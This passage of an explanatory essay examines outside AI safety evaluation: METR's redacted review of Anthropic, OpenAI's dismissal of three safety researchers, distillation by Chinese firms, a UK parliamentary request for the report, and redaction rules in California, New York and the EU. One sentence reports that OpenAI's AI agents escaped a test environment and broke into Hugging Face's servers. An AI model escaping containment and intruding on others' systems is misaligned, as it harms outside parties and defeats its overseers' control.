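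METR could publish its conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, which is one protection that users of Microsoft's restricted data seem to lack. Anthropic also let METR reveal the awkward difference between the two versions of the August report. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was redacting whatever embarrassed it, though readers can't rule out that it cut something worse.

METR does not always assess whether a restriction is justified. In March 2026 it read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February risk report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

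METR's access also depends on Anthropic, which could decline individual requests and has no obligation to invite METR back. Although Anthropic allowed more access than METR had expected, an evaluator that wants to return has some reason to be tactful.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

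On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the three had done.

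Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

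Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a genuine safety concern and break a confidentiality rule in the same conversation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the best evidence would be the messages OpenAI considers sensitive. If OpenAI is right, it had a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules, and a company that can't trust its staff with secrets will be reluctant to let evaluators in at all. But if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping with a review it had requested.

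The three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. This could happen whichever account is true, because a colleague who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell what she may safely say to METR and so has a reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce the problem without revealing secrets by publishing its rules on what employees may tell an evaluator it has invited.

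### Rivals, researchers and Parliament

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

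Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to the Reuters article "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals" (November 2026). An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, the most valuable leak is through the products that American companies sell.

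Redacting METR's report does not stop distillation. Withholding Mythos did prevent strangers from distilling its abilities, until Anthropic released a similar model. A company worried about helping rivals therefore has a strong reason to restrict its best models, but it makes its money by selling them, so restricting them costs it far more than restricting safety evidence.

The redactions may still hinder a foreign developer. A distilled model may reproduce some of the original's answers without revealing how the company that made it runs experiments or divides its computing power. A rival that had caught up through distillation would still want that knowledge to overtake the company. But the redactions shut out an outside reviewer more completely, because the reviewer has no other way to study the company's research.

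Some outside reviewers do get access. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a minister's confirmation on 3 December that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests the most capable models before companies deploy them. At Anthropic, METR instead studied records and interviewed staff. It neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Elected representatives have had less success. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, a trade-off she said Anthropic was still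 assessing.

Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. He argued that reasons not to publish the report were not reasons to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. He is right that neither of Anthropic's reasons applies directly to his committee, which does not build AI models. The remaining risk is a leak. If each of the committee's eleven members had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%.

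Two specialists from the AI Security Institute would reduce that to about 2% on the same assumption. They would also be better able to judge the evidence, and could tell the committee whether METR's conclusions followed from it. Parliament would get a second opinion without every member learning the secrets, though members would still have to trust the specialists. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress take the more forceful step of subpoenaing Anthropic.

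In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had already identified wider gaps in British regulation, including a lack of independent verification of safety claims, protection for whistleblowers, and legal powers to obtain access to models.

### What the law lets companies redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

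Companies can therefore withhold text under the Act solely to protect trade secrets, without weighing this against the loss of scrutiny. They don't routinely have to send the full text to anyone. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, but the public has no right to see these summaries. The Act also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but this protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

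New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 allowed developers to redact the safety protocols they published, but it also allowed state officials to demand a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

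European officials can see more than the public can. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks and model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. The public may get only a summary, from which companies can remove commercially sensitive information. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%".

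Companies must give the AI Office a model report when they put a model on the European market. Some of METR's evidence came from models that Anthropic was using internally and had not released. Even a regulator entitled to unredacted reports might therefore not learn about such models until months after they had begun to speed up the company's research.
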